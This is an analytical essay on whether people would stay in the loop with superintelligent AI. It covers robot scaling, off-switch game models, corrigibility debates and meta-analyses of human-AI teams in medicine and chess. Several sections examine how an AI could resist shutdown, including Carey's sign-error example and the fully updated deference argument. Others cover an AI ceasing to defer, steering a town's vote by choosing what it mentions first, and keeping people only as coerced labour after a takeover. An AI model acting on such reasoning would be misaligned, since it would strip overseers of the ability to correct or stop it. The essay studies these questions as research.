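Davidson and Hadshar estimate that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025. The table shows how long it would take to grow from 100,000 to larger numbers at different constant doubling times. The longest is the time the world's stock of robots most recently took to double.

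| Time to double | Years to 100 million robots | Years to 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 7 |
| 1 year | 10 | 13 |
| 2 years | 20 | 27 |
| 6 years | 60 | 80 |

Lee expects going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots to take 10 to 20 years. That is close to one doubling a year, so he and the optimists may disagree more about when someone will build a robot good enough to mass-produce than about how fast the number of robots could grow after that.

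*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) illustrates how long that wait could be. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often hard for machines. In the paper's numerical example, which is not a forecast, computers can take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. The gap of about 80 years follows from assuming that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. If the supply doubled every year instead, the gap would be about 23 years.

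People might remain necessary for a few last tasks. Binder argues that this wouldn't hold back growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. But this would work only if the freed workers could do the remaining task and lived where it was needed. People would also be essential throughout that growth, so the last few tasks could protect them even while machines did almost everything else.

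### People as a backup

Even a self-sufficient AI might keep some people in reserve. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that humans could survive as the AI's caretakers. A severe solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse could disable machines over a wide area but leave people largely unharmed and able to improvise repairs. Similarly, a driver might keep a paper map that is usually less useful than a satnav because it doesn't need a battery.

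A. Nobody concedes that an AI could almost certainly design a better backup than humans. It could store robots, spare parts and generators in shielded vaults, and switch a few on every year to test them. People in reserve would need food, clean water and medicine, which might come from the machines the disaster had disabled, and they might be generations removed from the last people to repair a power station. The AI could also try to build a backup that wasn't electronic, and Cotra expects that AI hardware might eventually resemble bacteria.

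People might add a little protection against a flaw that all the vaults shared, but a small group would be enough, as with catching errors. A. Nobody expects the AI to limit their numbers and condition them to be content, and thinks it might decide that even a slight risk of revolt was unacceptable.

### Being needed without having a say

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures an industry's dependence on people by how much its output would fall if it lost all its human workers. Today, every major industry would lose 100 percent. An industry reaches what she calls adequacy when machines alone can produce anything at all, and supremacy when removing people would increase output. If an AI killed everyone before its own supply chain reached adequacy, it would destroy itself too. Between adequacy and supremacy, the AI could survive killing everyone, but its output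 would fall.

If machines alone could keep 5 percent of production going and then double their output every year, they would be back at the old level in a little over four years. An AI in a hurry would have a strong reason to keep people working, while a patient one might accept the lost production. Machines that could barely keep production going without people would probably increase their output more slowly at first, which would make the loss larger.

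Even before adequacy, people might have no control over what they were building. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. The engineer with the earpiece is in the loop as a contributor, because the turbine can't run until she has tightened the bolt, but she is an approver only if she can refuse and her refusal changes what happens.

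Whether workers could stop the AI by refusing to work depends partly on how many of them it needs. If it needs tens of millions of people across mines, ports and power grids, it has to keep much of society running, and a large enough strike could shut it down. If it needs only a few thousand, Cotra points out that a small group might be enough, coerced or willing. It would then make no difference if everyone else refused.

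Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and that rulers who live off oil can often ignore their people. By the same reasoning, workers whom an AI couldn't replace might win concessions, such as legal rights or a veto over new plants. They would have to win these while they were still needed and find some way to enforce them afterwards. Each strike would also give the AI another reason to build robots that could do the strikers' work.

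## The case that people are the source of the goals

Robots might one day do every physical job in a power plant's supply chain, but there would be no reason to build the plant unless people wanted the electricity. If an AI's purpose is to do what people want, an engineer who reviews its plans can help it learn what that is, even if she is slow at checking valves. She may know that the town would accept a smaller plant to keep its swimming beach, which would change which plant the AI should build.

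People could be the source of the goals because they know what they want better than the AI does, or because they want to choose for themselves. An AI that studied people long enough might learn everything they know about their own wishes, but if it made their choices for them, they would no longer be choosing for themselves.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants designers to build AI that tries to satisfy people's preferences without being given a fixed goal. The AI would start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Russell told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technology, that what people ask for is evidence of what they want, but "it's not ground truth." King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, but Russell thinks a well-designed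 robot would have told him that he really wanted only a few gold objects of his choosing.

Russell's slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019) include a small example of this kind of learning. A person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, but her robot doesn't know this. She first picks two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes her 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. If she takes two staples, worth $1.02 to her, the robot makes 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she takes one of each, worth $1.00, it makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. Giving up two cents at the start to teach the robot leaves her about four dollars better off.

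### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) uses a simple model to examine when such an AI would let a person stop it. The AI is considering an action and has three options. It can act before the person can stop it, it can switch itself off, or it can defer, which means it announces the action and waits for the person to allow it or switch the AI off.

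Let U be what the action is worth to the person, which may be negative. The AI wants to do as well as possible for her, but it only knows how likely each value of U is. Acting at once gives her the average value, E[U], and switching off gives her 0. If the AI defers and she judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. She then gets the larger of U and 0, so on average

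value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)]

This average can't be lower than E[U] or 0, because the larger of two numbers is never less than either of them. If the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through Russell's example of an AI assistant that might book an expensive hotel for its owner. The AI thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the AI asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If she refuses, she gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once.

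If these figures were in millions of dollars and the AI were planning the power plant, the town's answer would be worth $8 million. If each day of waiting cost $1 million regardless of the answer, the AI would wait up to eight days, because waiting would be the efficient way to reach its goal.

The AI has to see the person's decision about whether to switch it off as a sign of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with an AI that treats being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike. That AI would learn nothing from the person's decision, so it would never do better by leaving the off switch in place.

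Asking also helps only if the AI doubts what the owner will say. Suppose the AI narrows its estimate of the hotel's worth to between 5 and 15. It still doesn't know exactly how much she wants the hotel, but it knows she would say yes. Booking and asking are then both worth 10 on average, so asking adds nothing, and any delay would make it the worse choice.

Designers could try to keep the AI asking people what they want by making it less certain of the answer than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this gives the AI more reason to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

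### When people answer wrongly

So far the owner has always known whether she wants the hotel. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability q, whatever the hotel is worth to her. Asking is then worth

18 × (1 − q) − 8 × q = 18 − 26q

The 8 is the average loss if she approves every hotel she doesn't want. Asking her is better than booking right away as long as q is below about 0.31, so it is worth asking her even if she is wrong almost a third of the time.

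Neth also considers an AI that is already confident, with U anywhere between −10 and 90. The table compares the two cases.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Value of asking, U from −40 to 60 | Value of asking, U from −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 17.7 | 40.1 |
| 2% | 17.5 | 39.7 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| 31% | 9.9 | 27.8 |
| *Booking at once* | *10.0* | *40.0* |

If the owner is wrong more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the confident AI does better to book without asking. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident AI would have no reason to defer. People misspeak, deceive themselves and sometimes lie about what they want, so a superintelligence that knew them well could often have no reason to defer to them.

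A fixed error rate may overstate how often people are wrong when the stakes are high, since they presumably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula in which the chance of a wrong answer shrinks as the stakes grow. With one setting of that formula, the owner is wrong 27 percent of the time about a hotel worth 10 or −10 to her, but less than 2 percent of the time about one worth −40. Over the range from −40 to 60, she is wrong about 14 percent of the time on average. Asking her is worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 if she made the same number of mistakes regardless of the stakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the AI might have, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

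Some people shouldn't control the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler couldn't tell if it was driving badly. Yudkowsky and Soares might say that we would all be toddlers next to a superintelligence. But even a toddler who can't judge driving can judge quite well whether she is hungry. The comparison is therefore more convincing for questions about how to build the plant than about what the town wants from it.

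Neth also distinguishes deferring to people from listening to them. If the confident AI defers to an owner who is wrong 2 percent of the time, she gets 39.7 on average. If it hears her answer and then decides for itself, she gets 40, the same as if it had booked at once, because it would book the hotel even if she said no. An AI can therefore be willing to hear what people think and still have no reason to give them a veto. People might contribute when their answers are informative enough to change its mind, but it wouldn't need their approval.

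### How much an AI should obey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a longer relationship, in which a person orders an action at each step and the AI either carries it out or does something else. Both want what is best for the person, but only she knows her preferences, and she sometimes gives orders that don't serve them.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that always obeying a person is an AI's best policy only if she never gives a bad order. Otherwise, an AI with an accurate model of her can do better by working out what she wants and sometimes disobeying. For instance, a self-driving car should give way when its owner takes the wheel because it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches it to manual by accident.

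In the simulations, the AI obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only orders to do what was already the best choice, which it would presumably have done anyway. The person in this model started out in charge and ended up giving orders that made no difference, but she got better results than if the AI had always obeyed her.

That good outcome depends on the AI's model of her. Milli and colleagues also simulated AIs that left out some of the things the person cared about, and these AIs obeyed too little. Suppose the power plant's AI thinks the town cares only about cost and speed. The town orders it to use a more expensive and slower site because the cheaper one would ruin the beach. No weighting of cost and speed explains that order, so the AI concludes that the town has made a mistake and builds on the beach. In the simulations, AIs that considered too many things erred in the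 safer direction, by obeying more than they needed to.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for an AI to check whether its model of people is missing something. The AI obeys every order for a while and counts how many it would have followed anyway, judging each as if it were the first. If it would have refused many of them, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, an AI that ran this check over its first ten orders did better than one without it when its model was missing something, and just as well when it wasn't. Milli and colleagues conclude that AIs should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are much better.

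Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that a check for one kind of error leaves the AI uncorrectable when it has another kind. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10 percent of cases the AI's program contains a sign error, so it counts the −50 as +54.

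The faulty AI always takes the risky action, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5 percent of cases the person loses 50 as a result, which lowers her average by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so on average she would be better off without the AI.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to respect it. When the person tries to stop the faulty AI, it can infer that the action matters most to her in this case, but the sign error makes it treat that as a reason to continue. Carey compares this with an AI programmed to stop on command, whatever it believes. The person can then order the safe action and stop the AI if it goes wrong. She gains 1 in the 90 percent of cases where the program is sound and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

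However, even this AI might avoid the switch. Carey considers rewarding it for accepting shutdown. If the reward is too large, a sound AI will switch itself off and do no work. If the reward only matches what the AI would have gained by carrying on, it will still avoid the switch whenever doing so brings even a small extra benefit.

Carey's criticism applies beyond his own example, which uses invented numbers and an unusually simple mistake, a sign error. People most need an off switch when the designers have made an error that nobody noticed, and in that case the AI in the off-switch game may have no reason to leave the switch alone. A person's place in the loop is more secure if her veto is built into the machine than if the AI consults her because it expects to learn from her, at least until the AI can get around the veto.

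### After the AI has learned all it can

An AI might stop deferring even if its program contained no error of this kind. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that an AI unsure of its goal can do more than act on its best guess or let people switch it off. It can also avoid being switched off, learn as much as possible about what people want, and then act.

Suppose an AI has narrowed people's wishes down to two possibilities. If it divides its efforts between them, it achieves 50 out of a possible 100, whichever is right. People know which is right but are less capable, so they would achieve 60 by themselves. The AI therefore prefers being switched off to acting without knowing. But if finding out would lower the possible 100 to 95, the AI prefers finding out to being switched off. Because it can predict this, it has reason to protect itself even before it has learned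 anything.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this. In their game, the person's decision about the off switch is the AI's only source of information. They acknowledge that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide.

Making some of the AI's uncertainty permanent wouldn't help, according to Arbital. If people know the answer, the AI can learn it by watching what they do. If nothing they do could reveal it, the AI has no reason to consult them and will do whatever is best on average across the remaining possibilities, just as if that average had been its goal from the start.

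The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (October 2022) illustrated the problem using the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so people can help by telling it. After that, they have nothing more to offer it, and protesting about the paperclips will not change its mind.

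Russell and Yudkowsky both responded in the post. Russell objected that this AI is completely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out from the start that people might not want paperclips. He argued that a sensible AI would begin with weak beliefs about what people want, then act cautiously and ask permission while it learned. He added that even waiting and watching is an action, and that an AI using scarce resources or blocking a railway line would have reason to ask whether it could continue. If the AI ended up slightly wrong about what people wanted, and they got 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, that would still probably be far more than they could achieve by themselves.

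Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to learn anything worth the resources, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people now know how to write to end up so far from human values that acting on the result would destroy everything people care about. If somebody found a perfect rule, the AI would do what people want, but it still wouldn't let them correct it.

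Russell's 99.9 percent measures the result, and a small error in the AI's idea of what people want could make the result much worse than that. A spacesuit could meet 999 of its 1,000 specifications and still fail if the missing one is the seal on the helmet. But Yudkowsky's claim about every known learning rule is a prediction, and the paperclip example assumes the kind of error whose likelihood is in dispute. *Astral Codex Ten* does not take a side and suggests that the two disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong idea of human wishes that nobody could correct.

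The two views differ much less on whether a superintelligence would keep asking people what they want. Under either view, an AI that consults people for information has less reason to do so as it learns. If Russell is right, people could get nearly everything they want from a machine that hardly ever needs to check with them. That would be good for them, but the information they provide would no longer be a reason to keep them in the loop.

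### Wishes that keep changing

An AI could never finish learning what people want if their wishes kept changing. Astral Codex Ten observes that people want different things at different times, and that what someone wants on a bad day may not be what their best self wants. Suppose an AI is 99 percent sure which of two sites a town prefers, and the town has a 5 percent chance each year of switching to the other. After ten years without news, the AI should be only about 67 percent sure which site the town prefers.

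This gives the AI a lasting reason to observe people, but not necessarily to wait for them. It could notice that more families had started using the beach and update its estimate without asking anyone. A person would be in the loop only if the AI could learn something by asking that it couldn't learn by watching and predicting.

That seems most likely when people form a wish by deciding. A jury has no verdict before it deliberates, and most people in the town may have no view on the two sites until they have looked at the plans, argued with their neighbours and heard from the family whose farm is on one of them. Until then, the AI has no preference to find. A superintelligence might predict the outcome of the discussion very well, but it would be predicting a decision the town hadn't yet made.

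But an AI could ask people about everything and still leave them with very little influence, because it could also affect what they decide. Suppose the town would choose the riverside site if it heard about the jobs first, and the hill if it heard about the beach first. An AI that chooses which to mention first then chooses the site, even though the town votes. Neth notes that an AI's proposal might change the preferences it is asking about, and that the AI might have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. He cites Russell's similar worry about social media algorithms designed to maximise engagement.

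People could reduce this risk by choosing the procedure themselves, for example by having supporters of each site speak in a random order. But the AI would follow that procedure only if it cared how people reached their decision as well as what they decided.

### Wanting to decide, and wanting human work

People may value being asked even when the AI already knows the answer. Consider again the hotel that is worth between 5 and 15. The AI's owner will approve the booking, and the AI knows this, so it would learn nothing useful by asking her. But if being consulted is worth 3 to her, asking yields 13 and booking at once yields 10. Asking is then better as long as the delay reduces the value by less than 3. This holds however well the AI can predict her answer, because she values giving it herself.

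*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence could leave room for human choices, contrary to what some people think. It compares the AI's influence on the world to that of the laws of physics. Everything people do obeys those laws, yet we don't usually say that physics forces anyone's decisions. A superintelligence could likewise organise the world and leave decisions and their consequences to people. The comparison shows that this arrangement is possible, but an AI, unlike the laws of physics, might have a stake in what people choose.

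People might not insist on deciding much, though. One speaker in Wiblin's interview expects them to hand over more and more decisions to AI, which could become their closest adviser on anything from ethical dilemmas to how to vote. Many would be happy to let it guide them where they had no strong views. The owner who values choosing a hotel at 3 may value choosing her electricity tariff at nothing, or even pay to avoid it. An AI that respected her wishes would ask her about the hotel but not the tariff. The wish to decide therefore protects a human role only in the decisions people care about, which may be a small share of those an economy needs.

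People may also want things because a person made them. A cheap chess program plays better than any human, yet people still follow the human world championship and pay to enter tournaments that no human would win if computers could play. If they wanted only to see the best moves, they would watch two programs play. Buyers also pay far more for an original painting than for a copy they couldn't tell apart from it. Part of that price is for rarity or as an investment, so it overstates what they would pay for human work alone. The preference also has limits, since most people who need a chair buy a factory-made one.

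The limit on wages described earlier doesn't apply to this kind of demand. When the engineer writes safety reports, she can't charge more than it would cost the AI to write them. But an AI can't make a human-made chair at any price. If a buyer will pay $200 for one and only $20 for an identical chair from a machine, a carpenter can earn most of the difference, even if machines become a thousand times cheaper. The buyer has to be able to tell the chairs apart, so an AI willing to forge the carpenter's label could take this income away.

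The buyers also need money. Suppose people spend a tenth of their income on things made by other people and the rest on food, power and other goods produced by machines. If they begin with $100 and have no other income, the first round of spending brings human workers $10, the second $1, and the third 10 cents. People couldn't live by selling things to one another unless they also owned part of the machine economy, received payments from it, or had customers there. Demand for human work could keep some people busy and well paid, but it couldn't support everyone by itself.

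### A goal that includes people

If an AI's goal is for people to do something themselves, as when a hiker wants to walk up a mountain rather than be flown to the top, the claim that humans are almost never the most efficient solution doesn't apply. That claim compares people with other means to an end, but here their participation is part of the end. The AI can still make the rest of the work more efficient. For example, if it wants a town to choose its own power plant, it can design two options in a second and then wait a month for the vote. By Amdahl's law, the vote limits how much the AI can speed up the whole process, but the AI can't skip it and still achieve its goal, because the town wouldn't have made the choice.

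A careless version of the goal would protect people much less. If the AI wants a human to approve each plan, it could keep one obedient person in a room to approve them all. If it wants most of the town to vote yes, it could learn which half-truths persuade people to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about symmetry applies to participation too, since an AI will look for the most efficient way to satisfy its goal as it understands it. To protect the people now alive, the goal would have to be about their own informed choices, including the choice to refuse.

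The AI also has to have the goal. The AI in the earlier example valued paintings but had no reason to care who painted them. A human buyer's preference for human work affects what an AI does only if the AI serves that buyer or wants her money. An AI with other goals could understand that the town wanted to vote and still not wait for the result.

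## Whether adding a person improves the result

An AI that wanted the town to choose its own power plant would wait for the vote even if people chose badly, but if it only wanted a good plant, it would include an engineer only if her help made the plant better. Nobody can test whether people would improve a superintelligence's work, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people work with present-day AI systems, and some also measure how well the AI does alone.

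### Pooling the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many allowed several comparisons, for a total of 370.

The experiments used different scoring systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every comparison to a common measure called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. A small correction allows for experiments with few participants. If engineers average 70 points on a test without an AI and 75 with one, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is 0.5. A negative g would mean that they scored lower with the AI.

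On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), with a g of 0.64. On the engineers' test, that would raise the average from 70 to about 76. But people with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of −0.23, so there was no average synergy. If the AI alone averaged 80 on the test, the engineers and the AI together would average about 78.

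The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, working together beat both of them (g = 0.46). Adding a person to an AI that was already better made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). A superintelligence would nearly always be better than the person, so the second finding is more relevant here.

In one set of tests, adding a person to equally accurate AIs made the result worse in one task and better in another. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. When identifying birds in photographs, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time and people alone 81 percent, but together they were right 90 percent of the time.

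Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can't spot a fake review, for example, may also fail to notice when the AI has misjudged one. This fits the finding, described earlier, that a person improves on a more accurate AI only if they are right more often than wrong when they override it.

The standard for synergy is slightly harsh because the pair has to beat whichever of the person and the AI scored higher alone. If the two are equally good, one will still score higher by luck, and someone deciding which to put on a job can't know in advance which it will be. Luck matters less when one of the two is far ahead, as a superintelligence would be.

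A more important limit is that in more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after the AI gave its view. The loss of 0.54 therefore mostly measures what happens when the less capable partner decides. An AI that only took the engineer's advice could ignore her when it judged her to be wrong, so the experiments are stronger evidence against having people approve decisions than against having them contribute.

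The kind of task mattered too. The average g for a person and an AI together, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the comparisons involved creating something, and the gain there could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is hard to explain by chance.

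Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, building a power plant and designing an experiment, are closer to creating something than to picking from a list. Adding a person did less harm when the task was to create something, and may have helped. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute this to people supplying the idea while the AI filled in the routine parts. If they are right, any benefit would disappear once the AI also had better ideas than people.

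### Repeating the test with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older and simpler systems than today's chatbots. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) warns that the results may not apply to people working with current models.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, an update that covers only generative AI. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. In 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

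That loss is larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to 0.20, so the increase doesn't show that people are now more of a hindrance. The update does show that the general result still holds with much more capable AI. Better models have helped people improve, but they haven't by themselves made the combination of people and AI better than the stronger of the two alone.

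The results varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. An average like −0.35 is therefore a poor guide to any particular job. A person may add a lot in some jobs and do serious damage in others.

The experiments that tested the AI alone may also be unusual. There were only 54 of them, compared with 451 that tested whether AI helped people. Researchers might be more likely to test an AI alone when they expect it to do well, which would make adding a person look worse than it usually is.

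Another concern is that AI agents did most of the analysis. They searched for papers, decided which qualified and copied the numbers, while Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on another company's model then repeated some of the work. It agreed with 90 percent of the first decisions about which papers to consider and 83 percent of the final decisions about which to include. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes taken from 30 papers. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so Vaccaro and colleagues want larger checks by independent people.

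### Dividing the work

Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work in advance. Their average g against the better of the person or AI alone was 0.22, but with so few experiments this could easily have been chance. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, whether the comparison was with people alone or with the better of the two.

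Suppose inspecting an old power plant involves reading handwritten repair logs and then calculating how worn each part is. An engineer reads 90 percent of the logs correctly but gets 60 percent of the calculations right. An AI reads 60 percent of the logs correctly and gets 99 percent of the calculations right. Both steps have to be right, so the engineer working alone succeeds 54 percent of the time and the AI working alone succeeds 59 percent of the time. If the engineer reads the logs and the AI does the calculations, they succeed 89 percent of the time.

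This works because nobody has to decide whom to believe. The engineer never sees the calculations, so she can't spoil them. But she has to be better than the AI at some part of the job. If the AI learned to read 95 percent of the logs correctly, it would succeed 94 percent of the time alone, and giving her the logs would bring that back down to 89 percent.

The evidence on dividing work between people and AI is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. And even if dividing the work gives better results than the average combination, it may not beat the better of the person or the AI working alone, because the average combination did worse than that.

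### Doctors

Yudkowsky and Soares give medicine as one of two examples of people making an AI's work worse. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that doctors who use AI for diagnosis "often do worse than the AI operating alone."

The best-known evidence comes from a trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024). Fifty American doctors had an hour to answer up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as medical websites. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and suggested what to do next. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer each case alone three times.

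In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to design a better way for doctors and AI to work together. They used the same cases and scoring system with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to act as a colleague. The model produced its own assessment, listed where it and the doctor's agreed and disagreed, and commented on both. Some doctors saw the model's assessment before giving their own answers, and others saw it afterwards.

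| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

(The figures from Goh and colleagues are medians and the others are averages. Everett and colleagues' abstract gives 90 percent for the AI alone.)

In the first trial, GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' performance, even though it did far better than they did. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and that it didn't examine why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

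In the second trial, the doctors came close to the AI's score. After hearing the AI's opinion, the doctors who had answered first improved their diagnoses and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The AI still had the highest score, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and with only 30 AI answers the trial could easily have missed a real gap of a few points. The trial shows that much of the earlier loss came from how doctors and AI worked together, but not that doctors added anything to what the AI could do alone.

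The AI's judgement may also have been less independent of the doctor's than intended. Everett and colleagues told it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. If the doctor's opinion influences the AI's, the two are more likely to make the same mistakes.

The AI working "alone" in these trials also had human help. Doctors had examined the patients, ordered the tests and written up the results, and Goh and colleagues had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts. They caution that their trial doesn't show that AI should diagnose patients without a doctor's oversight. An AI that has to question a confused patient might do worse than one that reads a doctor's clear summary.

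Some newer evidence addresses this objection. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a test in which Google's medical AI had to draw out the information itself in 159 simulated examinations. Physicians judging the examinations approved of the AI's history-taking in 85 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for human doctors. But simulated patients may be easier to question than real ones.

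The article reports on an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once an AI is consistently better than doctors, putting a doctor in the loop to correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance." One co-author runs a medical AI company, and another has investments in that company and in OpenAI.

Several of the essay's examples compare AI with doctors rather than with doctors who use AI. In one, an OpenAI model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 difficult cases, while 20 doctors given a subset of those cases did so in 16 percent. This suggests the AI was far more accurate than the doctors, but it doesn't show that a doctor working with the AI would have made its diagnoses worse.

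Reviews that include doctors working with AI have less dramatic results. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that doctors with AI did not always do better than AI alone, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Neither finding means that adding a doctor usually made the result worse.

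AI can also make doctors perform worse. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes a study by MIT researchers in which radiologists made less accurate diagnoses when they used an AI tool. But AI helped in another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 6.5 points, although they took about two minutes longer per case.

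Long-term use of AI might reduce what doctors can add. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel. After the endoscopists began using AI routinely, they found a growth in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. The study included only 19 endoscopists, and their patients before and after the change differed in ways that could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, people could become worse at catching an AI's mistakes while those mistakes also become harder to detect.

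Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that doctors with AI often do worse than the AI alone, if "often" doesn't mean "nearly always". How much worse they do depends greatly on how they work with the AI, and in the best-designed of these trials they did almost as well as the AI alone.

### Chess

Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is chess. They write that a person and an AI playing together do better than a person alone but worse than an AI alone. For years, people used chess to argue that the pair would do better than an AI alone.

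In 1997, the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In the freestyle tournaments of the 2000s, players could use any help they liked, including chess programs. People called a human and a program playing together a "centaur". Case's *How To Become A Centaur* claims that a centaur could beat a computer playing alone, because grandmasters were better at long-term strategy and programs were better at searching millions of possible moves ahead.

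The most famous freestyle result came in 2005, when a team called ZackS, with no strong human player, beat a team that included a grandmaster. UX Tigers, a design blog, says that ZackS played whatever move the program recommended. If so, the stronger players lost because they interfered with their program. Kasparov instead credited the amateurs on the winning team with skill at directing several computers. On his account, people added a great deal, though not mainly through skill at chess.

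Writers also disagree about whether and when centaurs lost their lead. Coey (2026) says the best centaurs were better than any program or person alone from 2005 until around 2014. According to Medical Economics, programs had overtaken them by 2017. KevinMD's *The parallel evolution of computer chess and AI in health care* (2025) claims they are still the strongest players.

Human-computer teams still compete in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use programs, and the great majority of games between its best players now end in draws. A player can choose which lines the program examines more deeply and can compare evaluations from several programs. Players aren't penalized for spending a long time on this, as long as they keep to the time limit.

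The draws suggest that people can no longer add much, but they don't prove that people add nothing. If both sides play almost perfectly, the game will probably be a draw whether or not a person helped. A player who could turn one draw in 100 into a win, on average, would still have about a 37 percent chance of getting no such win in a 100-game match. Correspondence games also pit one human-computer team against another, so they can't show how a program would do alone.

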